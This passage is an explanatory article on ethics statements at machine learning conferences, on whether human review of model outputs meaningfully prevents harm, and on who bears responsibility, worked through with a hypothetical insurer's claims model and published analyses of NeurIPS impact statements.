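# Ethics statements, human oversight and responsibility for harm in machine learning research

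## Ethics statements, human oversight and the meanings of responsibility

An ethics statement is a passage in a research paper on the harms and benefits that the work may bring. Machine learning researchers began writing many of them in 2020, when one of the field's biggest conferences made them compulsory. If a paper describes a system that people already use or soon will, its authors often respond to a possible harm by saying that a person reviews the output. This shifts part of the responsibility for the harm to the reviewer, who may have had no part in writing the paper. Whether the reviewer can fulfil that responsibility depends on what they know about the system and what they have the power to change.

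Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, whose organisers have introduced other measures alongside the ethics statement. A checklist is a form that authors submit with a paper, answering set questions about its risks, data and methods. In an ethics review, reviewers appointed by the organisers assess a submitted paper for ethical concerns, in addition to the ordinary scientific review. Some conferences also have an industry track, a part of the programme reserved for papers on applied or deployed systems. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) note in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* that the results of company research often move quickly into products and services.

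### From a proposal to a form

In March 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers weigh the likely negative effects of computing research as well as the positive ones, and called for formal guidelines to help them. A few conference committees had already judged ethics case by case. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe a 2015 article whose researchers had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without telling them. After long debate, the committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the article with a statement at the top noting the controversy.

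In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) went further and required every submission to include a "broader impact statement", its name for an ethics statement, covering positive and negative consequences for society. If the work was very theoretical, authors could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers sent that year, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic datasets.

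Those conditions look modest, partly because of their timing. Prunkl and colleagues compare the NeurIPS requirement with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. A board reviews research before it starts and considers the effects on participants. As Deng and colleagues point out, boards deliberately exclude what the findings might later do to society, and the law often requires them to. A conference statement covers those later effects but comes after the work is finished, when a reviewer can get a paragraph rewritten or a dataset withdrawn but can hardly ask for a different system. Prunkl and colleagues also feared that the requirement would give the impression that individual researchers are best placed to judge the effects of their own work, when reducing harm takes many parties.

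In 2021 NeurIPS relaxed the rule and moved a prompt about negative effects into a longer checklist, to give authors more guidance and flexibility. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the society for research on the computer processing of language, appointed an ethics committee for its 2021 conference. According to ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, the committee could recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, and would review the final version of each conditionally accepted paper again. A compulsory checklist followed at the end of that year. Until then, authors had only been strongly encouraged to fill in separate forms on ethics and reproducibility, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December*.

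The other two large venues kept the statement. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) calls it an impact statement, and its 2024 rules already mention one. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) wrote a code of ethics and left the statement to the authors' judgement.

### The rules in 2026

The table sets out the current rules. The ACL row covers ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences. The ICLR row covers the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Authors submitted papers for the 2027 conference in September 2026. Program chairs are the researchers who run paper selection.

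| Venue | Required | Optional | Published | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist, inside the paper's file | A section on broader impacts | Checklist, reviews and discussion of accepted papers; the ethics review only if the authors choose | Yes, by the program chairs in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement; a two-sentence stock text will do in many cases | Fuller discussion | Original and final versions, reviews and discussion of accepted papers | Yes, by the program chairs in extreme cases |
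| ACL Rolling Review, late 2026 | Checklist and a section on limitations | A section on ethical considerations | Checklist, as an appendix to accepted papers | Yes, if authors breached the code of ethics or dealt inadequately with legitimate concerns |
| ICLR 2026 and 2027 | Acknowledgement of the code of ethics; from 2027 also a statement on the use of AI | Ethics statement of up to one page | All submissions and their reviews, including rejected papers | Yes, at any point, for breach of the code |

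A compulsory statement can still be nearly empty. If their work has only the familiar consequences of progress in the field, ICML lets authors copy a ready-made statement that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warn that this text will be in plain view if someone later flags the paper. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist but not a section on broader impacts. At ICLR, the newest compulsory section covers the authors' use of AI tools, while the ethics statement is still only recommended in the ICLR guidelines for 2027, as it was in the ICLR guide for 2026.

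*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) counts 23 questions on the ACL form. Five introduce a topic, such as experiments or human participants, and the other 18 go into detail. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable. Question A2 is about the work's potential risks. Authors who answer yes must say where the paper contains the relevant discussion, and those who answer no must give a reason. Answering no does not count against the paper, but ACL Rolling Review rejects without review any submission that systematically leaves out both these locations and reasons. The section "What checklists and ethics reviewers change" covers how carefully authors fill in the form.

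Since EMNLP 2025, readers have also been able to see the answers, under a rule announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The answers contain little detail. In *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form attached to their ACL paper, Ruan and Gurevych (2026) answered A2, the question about risks, with a tick and the names of the relevant sections, so readers have to turn to those sections to learn what the risks are.

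Few papers reach an ethics review. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes a second round of review, held mainly when the ordinary reviewers or chairs flag a concern. The ethics reviewers give advice and suggest mitigations, meaning steps that make a named harm less likely or less severe, but they make no decisions, and papers are rarely rejected on their advice. Limited capacity also restricts how many papers are reviewed. In 2023, ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 and returned to lower-scoring papers only if they were being considered for acceptance.

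In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) ask reviewers deciding whether a paper needs a full ethics review to look at its context and application, and at whether the authors took the necessary precautions and described them. They say that neither high stakes, as in work on automated grading, psychotherapy or crime prediction, nor the lack of an ethics section is enough on its own to require a full review.

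One such precaution is a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in a system's training or decisions. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* discusses this precaution in an example of how not to write an ethics review. In the example, an imaginary paper describes a model that is right only 60% of the time and that its authors have deployed in their country's education system. The reviewer tells them to withdraw it or to insist on a human in the loop at all times. The guidelines object that 60% may be the best anyone can achieve, and that a human in the loop is "one possibility, but not the only one". The example doesn't specify what the human would look at, or how that person would recognise the 40% of answers that are wrong.

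### An insurer and its adjuster

In a hypothetical case, an insurer publishes a paper on a model that reads claims and recommends approving or denying each one. The model handles 10,000 claims a month and is wrong on 5% of them, so each month it makes 500 wrong recommendations, some to deny valid claims and others to pay invalid ones. According to the ethics statement, a trained adjuster makes the final decision.

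How much the adjuster helps depends on two rates, and the authors report neither. Let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that the adjuster catches, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the adjuster overturns by mistake. The number of wrong final decisions in a month is then

500 × (1 − *c*) + 9,500 × *f*.

An adjuster who catches half of the errors and spoils 1% of the good recommendations leaves 250 + 95 = 345 wrong decisions, a real improvement on 500. If the same adjuster spoils 3% of the good ones, the total is 250 + 285 = 535, and the insurer would have made fewer mistakes with no adjuster at all. Because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones, review reduces the total only if *c* is more than 19 times *f*. (The sum treats all mistakes as equal, which a claimant with a wrongly denied claim would dispute.)

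A reader could not tell from the phrase "human in the loop" which job the adjuster has. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback from which the system learned. Suppose the insurer pays staff to mark old claims as rightly or wrongly decided and trains the next version of the model on their marks. Those staff are in a useful loop, but they do nothing for the claimant whose file the model misreads today. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, insist that feedback for learning is a genuine loop and that its designers never meant it as oversight. One person can do both jobs if the insurer also trains the model on the adjuster's corrections.

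Human oversight here means monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping a system while it is in use. It also varies in strength. Wilson and colleagues ask whether the system acts unless somebody stops it, or needs a person's instruction to act. Engineers sometimes call the first, weaker arrangement "human on the loop", since the person can intervene but does not have to.

At the insurer, there is a large difference between requiring an adjuster's approval and allowing an adjuster to intervene. If an adjuster must sign every letter before it goes out, reviewing 10,000 files a month at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, the working time of five or six people. The ethics statement mentions only "a trained adjuster". If letters go out automatically unless an adjuster stops them, an adjuster who opens 500 files at random will come across about 25 of the wrong recommendations, and the other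 475 will go out unseen. The statement could describe either arrangement. Even if every letter needs a signature, a hurried adjuster can sign without reading the file.

Wilson and colleagues would stop using the term "loop" for decision systems altogether, because it hides differences of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues keep the term and define it broadly enough to include labelling data. The narrower usage is safer for judging an ethics statement, since only a person who works on live cases can stop a wrong denial before it reaches the claimant.

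### Who is responsible, and in what sense

Such cases often involve five roles. The researcher designs the method and writes the paper. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on real cases. The overseer reviews the system's output or can override it. The affected person bears the consequences, and has usually neither read the paper nor met any of the others. In the invented case, the insurer is both developer and deployer, and it employs the researchers and the overseer, who is the adjuster. The claimant is the affected person. In other cases, separate organisations, such as a university, a software company and a hospital, may each hold one of these roles. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should work together on oversight. They find that oversight of AI agents, which are programs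 that carry out long tasks on their own, falls almost entirely on users.

Suppose the insurer refuses a valid claim for storm damage. The model misread the date of the storm, and the adjuster signed the refusal. The question of who is responsible has at least four meanings, which may have different answers.

Responsibility may refer to causes, without implying criticism. The adjuster helped cause the refusal, as did the researchers who chose the training data and the manager who set the number of files per day.

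Or it may be about whose duty it was to prevent the harm. A duty exists before anything goes wrong, and harm can still occur even if a person fulfils it. The adjuster has a duty to check files, and the insurer has a duty to give the adjuster the time and records needed to check them.

Blame is a judgement on how someone acted, and it is fair only if, among other conditions, the person could have known better and done otherwise. It is therefore fairer to blame an adjuster who had the weather record on the screen and ignored it than one who never saw it. "Arguments about when an overseer is responsible" discusses these conditions.

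Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Liability and blame can each exist without the other. For example, an insurer may owe a claimant money even though no employee deserves blame. Accountability is a duty to explain an outcome and answer for it to someone who can impose consequences, though the word is often used for all these kinds of responsibility.

The conferences' own texts switch between these meanings. ICML's *Research Ethics* means duty when it makes it the responsibility of authors to comply with the European Union's AI Act where it applies. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for the entire content of a paper, including any text a language model wrote, so they have to check it and answer for its faults. ICLR's code of ethics is less clear. It obliges "those responsible" for an unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible. If that means everyone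 who helped to cause the harm, the adjuster and the researchers both owe the claimant a remedy, but if it means whoever had the duty to prevent it, the obligation may lie with the insurer alone.

The sentence in the insurer's ethics statement is loose in the same way. Taken literally, it describes only who acts last. A reader may well take it as a promise that the adjuster has a duty to catch the model's mistakes, and after the storm claim somebody may cite it as evidence that the adjuster is to blame. The ICLR code requires researchers to disclose a system's limitations to the appropriate parties, including any party that may deploy it. Here the deployer is the insurer, the researchers' own employer, which already has the 5% figure and can decide whether to tell the adjuster.

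## Arguments about when an overseer is responsible

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two main conditions for blaming someone fairly, control (the person could have acted differently) and knowledge (the person could have known better). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three, because it splits control into influence over the event and freedom to choose one's actions. Computers complicate all three conditions. For example, an investigator usually has to trace the causes of a plane crash in many directions.

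The adjuster who signed the refusal of the storm claim had some control, because they could have declined to sign. They had less control if approving a recommendation took one click and overturning it took a written report and a supervisor's consent. Knowledge is harder to judge. An adjuster who never opened the weather record did not know that the model had the wrong date, but ignorance excuses only someone who could not reasonably have avoided it. The excuse fails if the record was one click away and the adjuster had time to read it, but if the insurer expected twelve files an hour, much of the blame for the adjuster's ignorance moves to whoever set that quota.

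So whether an overseer is responsible depends on how other people designed the job. When the overseer is not responsible, philosophers disagree about whether the people who designed the job are, or whether nobody is.

### Barriers and gaps

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. The first, the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to attribute a failure to any of them. At the insurer, these people would include the researchers, the staff who labelled old claims, the manager who set the quota and the adjuster. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which lets developers excuse errors they might have prevented. The third is blaming the computer itself, as when a call-centre worker tells the claimant that "the system" refused the claim. The fourth is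 that software companies own their products but accept little liability for them, which would matter if the insurer had bought its model from a vendor.

In each of these cases somebody is responsible, even if others struggle to identify that person or hold them to account. Andreas Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that machines that learn may cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions of being responsible. Such a harm is called a responsibility gap.

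Matthias starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual specifying what they will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control of the machine from the manufacturer, and with it responsibility. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this reasoning fails for a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because no manual can specify what it will do. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

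He thought that adding a human checker would often be impossible. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. He also ruled out supervision where a machine works too fast or has better information than the supervisor. The insurer faces a milder version of the problem. Its adjusters are able to check claims, but the more thoroughly they do so, the less money the model saves.

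For a system like the insurer's, the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggests. He argues that statistics cannot settle who is responsible for an error, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible. But the insurer's researchers can predict that about 500 of next month's recommendations will be wrong, even though they cannot tell which, and the insurer controls the decision to send the letters anyway. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind to choose.

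*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. In support of the first claim, Sven Nyholm has proposed treating people as the supervisors of autonomous systems, and so as responsible in the way a team leader is. Matthias himself gives an example that supports the second. He says that if a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. That seems right for a Mars vehicle, but it is much harder to accept when one company makes the same kind of mistake every month and keeps the money it should have paid out.

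Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that, to close the gap, society has to take on large technology companies and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This complaint about powerful people escaping responsibility is closer to Nissenbaum's barriers than to his earlier claim that nobody had enough control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that there are four responsibility gaps and that Matthias identified only one, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did, as when the adjuster can tell the claimant only that the model recommended refusal. In a public accountability gap, an institution cannot explain its decisions to the public or to those who act for it, such as a regulator. The active responsibility gap opens earlier, when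 people do not recognise, or cannot carry out, their duty to prevent harm. An ethics statement can widen this gap, because the researchers may take less care if they rely on the adjuster to check the output, as may an adjuster who relies on their testing of the model. Compensation would not close all four gaps, since a claimant who is paid may still never get an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

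Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes an operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's two main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times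 blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

On the Air France flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The plane stalled, and the angle between its wings and the oncoming air became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun to replace the sensors on that model, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

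Elish does not excuse the operators, whose actions made both accidents worse. Her complaint is that attention to them hides the designers, managers and regulators who determined what they could see and do. She also describes a case that went the other way. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time they reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on the causes and had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians had had no means of noticing the error. An operator is more exposed when the accident becomes public at once and they appear to have been in a position to stop it. The insurer's adjuster is exposed in this second way, because their signature is on the refusal letter, while the claimant sees neither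 the training data nor the quota. (Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. "Experiments on catching errors and assigning blame" covers tests of whom people blame.)

The overseer may also lose credit when things go well. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, the person in the crumple zone continually does the corrective work that prevents most failures, and others then attribute the resulting reliability to the AI. If the adjuster reduces wrong decisions from 500 to 345 a month, the insurer could advertise "AI-assisted decisions" that are 96.6% accurate, when the model alone achieves 95%. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find a related shift in work on AI safety. They argue that methods that rely on operators and users to notice risks end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers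 and to the people who use the tools.

### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, many states and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but not on what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They argued that being in the loop is not enough for such control, because a person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more, or may know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light goes on.

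Their definition has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. In Baum and colleagues' version, that person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

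In the storm case, the model misread the date of the storm, so the true date did not change the recommendation as it should have. This is a failure of tracking. An adjuster who compares the date with the weather record, rather than signing without looking, restores tracking for the model and adjuster taken together. Tracing might succeed in either case, because the head of claims, for example, may know the error rate and have approved the quota. The theory thus allows someone other than the overseer to be responsible, which the sentence about a trained adjuster obscures.

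It is less helpful for deciding whose reasons count, which Baum and colleagues say the framework leaves open. The insurer has a reason to pay valid claims and another to pay out less. A model that refuses every doubtful claim could track the second reason very well. The word "moral" in the definition is meant to exclude this, but someone must first decide what the insurer owes its customers in order to apply it.

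### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a system makes entirely on its own, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against them has four steps:

1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the assumption that people can oversee them.
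2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe.
4. They also let the agencies and vendors who chose the algorithm shift the blame to front-line staff.

Green supports the second step by examining three requirements that policymakers seem to have in mind when they call for meaningful oversight. The overseer must have the authority to override the algorithm, but people with this authority often choose the wrong recommendations to override. The overseer must understand the algorithm, but explanations can increase trust in recommendations that are wrong. The overseer must also not rely on the algorithm, but training does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when it is wrong. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the job, because agencies adopt an algorithm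 that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

He illustrates the later steps with statements by agencies and vendors. The Austrian Public Employment Service praised the precision of an algorithm for sorting job seekers, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm just a "second opinion" that a person reviews. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

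Green argues that if people must often override an algorithm because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve it or stop using it rather than rely on human review. He proposes that agencies justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start.

The second step has exceptions. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. If oversight works in some places, a particular claim of human review might be true, though a blanket requirement is still a poor policy. The fourth step still holds in those cases, because Green thinks that reliable oversight would also make leaders less accountable for choosing the system. Evidence that the insurer's adjusters are good would therefore answer the criticism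 in the second step but not the one in the fourth.

Wilson and colleagues build on Green's work with the term "humanwashing". Like greenwashing, it means presenting a product in the best possible light and leaving out its drawbacks, in this case by mentioning a human. They think the word "loop" helps people do this. In a robot's control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the motors. A person who joins this loop sees the information and can change the instructions. A decision about an insurance claim usually isn't a loop in this sense, because the information comes from many places and the outcome does not flow back to them. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means only telling them what is going on. A reader who sees the phrase in an ethics statement may therefore assume that a claims adjuster can control the system's decisions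 when the adjuster is only told about them.

They advise readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. This is a fair test of a claim that review prevents errors, but it could be too strict if the reviewer is there for another purpose.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

In 2023, the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed nine roles for humans in such systems. A person may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or be liable for harm. A person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the system. Some of these roles conflict with others or with the workload, since an adjuster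 meant to slow the process down can't also clear twelve files an hour.

Dignity might justify human review even if the machine were more accurate without it. Someone who has lost a roof may reasonably want another person to consider their case. Green acknowledges a similar philosophical argument, that treating individuals justly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions and particular circumstances. He also cites research in which people found being evaluated by algorithms dehumanising. But this argument supports human review only if the reviewer considers the case rather than signing the file unread.

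Contestability, the chance to challenge a decision, requires a reviewer whom the affected person can reach. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system, and asks whether the person subject to the decision has the opportunity to understand and question it. The insurer's adjuster works before the letter goes out and never speaks to the claimant. A second adjuster who heard appeals and could reverse refusals would give claimants a better chance to challenge a decision. However, that would help only the claimants who appeal, and Green criticises such review for placing the burden on people a decision has already harmed.

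It is also valuable to have somebody who must answer for harm. Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", a duty to give reasons to the people affected, which holds even without fault and is based on an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They developed the idea for AI agents and assign the duty to the principal, the person who sets an agent to work and specifies its limits in advance. In the insurance case, the nearest equivalent is whoever approved the model and the review process. An adjuster who has five minutes per file at the end of that process had little opportunity to take precautions. The argument therefore supports making someone clearly answerable, but it places that duty higher up than the ethics statement does.

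### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for an overseer to achieve this.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of this power. They also need epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it. They need self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also need fitting intentions. Someone who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down applicants of colour is not a safeguard, even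 though they have power, knowledge and self-control.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. So if the insurer's adjusters lack the power or knowledge to catch a kind of error, their review is not a mitigation for that error, and they are not to blame for missing it. More than one party can meet the conditions, so the insurer may be responsible whether or not an adjuster is.

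The account has two weak points. It defines epistemic access as knowledge that the overseer has, which would excuse the adjuster who had time on a quiet afternoon to open the weather record but didn't. Blaming that adjuster requires counting what they could and should have found out. The conditions are also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An insurer could therefore declare five minutes sufficient without contradicting the definition.

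*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions with ideas from work psychology. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

### Six questions about a claim of human review

The conditions, together with the criticisms by Green and Elish, suggest six questions for any paper that offers human review as a mitigation.

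1. What does the overseer see? Epistemic access depends on the system's input as well as its output, since a wrong recommendation can look sensible beside a wrong date.
2. How much time do they have? Time pressure reduces what an overseer can find out and, in extreme cases, whether they can act at all.
3. What may they change? This is causal power, including the cost of using it. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let errors pass.
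4. What independent information do they hold? People who see a system's answer first tend to notice the facts that agree with it.
5. How often do they catch errors? Only measurement can show whether the knowledge and power were sufficient.
6. Who answers for a miss? Without an answer, blame is likely to fall on the person nearest the machine.

None of the questions are about intentions, which a reader cannot inspect. The reader can partly substitute incentives, which are visible in the answers about time, overrides and misses.

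Suppose the insurer answers that the adjuster sees the model's one-page summary, including its reading of the storm date. The adjuster has five minutes, but searching the weather record, which is in a separate database, takes six. Adjusters may overturn a recommendation if they write a report. Nobody has measured how many errors they catch, and company policy makes them responsible for every final decision.

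Given these answers, the adjuster could not have caught the error in the storm claim while meeting the quota. They lacked epistemic access, so on Sterz and colleagues' account they are not morally responsible for missing it. The insurer is the better candidate for responsibility because it knew the error rate and set the working conditions. The company policy does not change this, because it gives the adjuster a duty without the means to fulfil it and so creates a moral crumple zone in advance.

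The insurer could improve several answers without hiring anyone. Reviewing 2,000 files at 25 minutes each takes the same time as reviewing 10,000 at five minutes each, and 25 minutes is long enough to search the weather record and form a view before opening the recommendation. Suppose a screening tool picks the 2,000 riskiest files, and these contain 400 of the 500 errors. If the adjusters catch 80% of those errors and wrongly change 1% of the 1,600 correct recommendations, they miss 80 errors, introduce 16 and leave 100 in files they never open. That makes 196 wrong decisions, compared with 345 when they hurried through every file and caught half the errors. But if the selected files contain only 200 of the errors, the total is 358, which is worse than before, so the screening tool needs oversight as well.

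Even with more time, an adjuster who notices that the model misreads storm dates can only correct individual letters, and the model will make the same mistake tomorrow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns and retrain or redesign the system. It adds compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the insurer, someone has to collect the adjusters' corrections and have the authority to withdraw the model.

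Measuring the catch rate takes planning, because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. If senior staff decide 400 random files without seeing the model's answers, they will find only about 20 model errors. An adjuster who caught 10 of those 20 might have a true catch rate between roughly 30% and 70%. The insurer could instead plant 200 files with known errors among the ordinary work. If adjusters caught 160 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, give or take about six percentage points, provided that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. The insurer would also have to count the correct recommendations that adjusters overturn.

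The insurer could make the head of claims responsible for errors that adjusters miss, since that person can change the quota, buy access to better records and suspend the model. Adjusters would still be responsible for their own carelessness. A claimant could then ask someone with the power to pay the claim why the company refused it.

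## What ethics statements say about harm and who should prevent it

A reader outside the insurer could answer few of the six questions about human review without help from the authors. An ethics statement is one place where authors could give that help. Several research teams have studied large numbers of published statements using content analysis, which means sorting passages into categories and counting them. The counts are good evidence of how often authors name a harm, or somebody who should prevent it, but much weaker evidence of what the authors believed.

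### The compulsory statements of 2020

NeurIPS 2020 provides the fullest record of ethics statements because it required one in every accepted paper. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898. The median length was 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

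Ashurst and colleagues also counted how many authors had opted out, for example by writing that the question did not apply to their work. They accepted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read each of the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opt-outs, of which 45 were borderline. The other 90% includes authors who wrote only about benefits, so it is a generous estimate of how many considered harm.

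The opt-out rates do not show that researchers at companies avoid the subject more than academics do, even though companies have products to protect. The rates were 11% for papers with only academic authors, 7% for papers with only industry authors and 9% for papers with both. But the industry figure comes from eight opt-outs among 122 papers, and five more would have brought it level with the academic rate. Nearly a third of all papers had authors from both groups, so company incentives may also have affected many academics. Opting out is also a poor measure of candour, because an author who wants to avoid discussing harm can write 200 words about benefits instead.

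There is some sign that authors emphasized benefits over harms. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call these word counts a crude proxy because they miss benefits stated without positive words, such as when an author writes that a method could be used in hospitals.

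*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a closer reading of statements from the same conference, and is more useful for understanding what authors wrote about responsibility. The researchers took statements in random order and grouped passages into themes. Nanayakkara did the coding and discussed it regularly with the other two, and they stopped at 300 statements, when new ones were adding little. The most common kind of impact was efficiency (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself, without saying who would benefit.

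In 64% of the statements, authors mentioned people or fields that the work might affect. They mentioned someone who might be responsible for dealing with negative effects in only 24%, and in another 7% they recommended a precaution without assigning it to anyone. Those they mentioned included practitioners, system designers, companies, policymakers, other researchers and, in a few cases, themselves. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not give separate counts for these groups, so it is unclear how often authors accepted responsibility and how often they assigned it to others.

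### Who should act, according to authors in 2021

NeurIPS made the statement optional in 2021 and asked authors to focus on negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9%. To check the search, they read twelve of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of impact in any. If a fifth of those 1,566 papers had discussed impact in other words, a sample of twelve would include none of them about 7% of the time, so the real share may be somewhat above a third.

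They then coded a random sample of 231 statements by whether the authors seemed to think they could do anything about a harm (agency) and whether they accepted that they should (responsibility). The table gives an example of each main category.

| Category | What the authors wrote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denied agency | Harm would come from malicious users, bad input or use in the wrong setting | The method "can be utilized for a variety of purposes beyond our control" |
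| Denied responsibility | There is no harm to deal with, or little | "we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts" |
| Assigned to practitioners | People who apply the method should look out for harm | "practitioners need to pay sufficient attention to various perspectives on their problems" |
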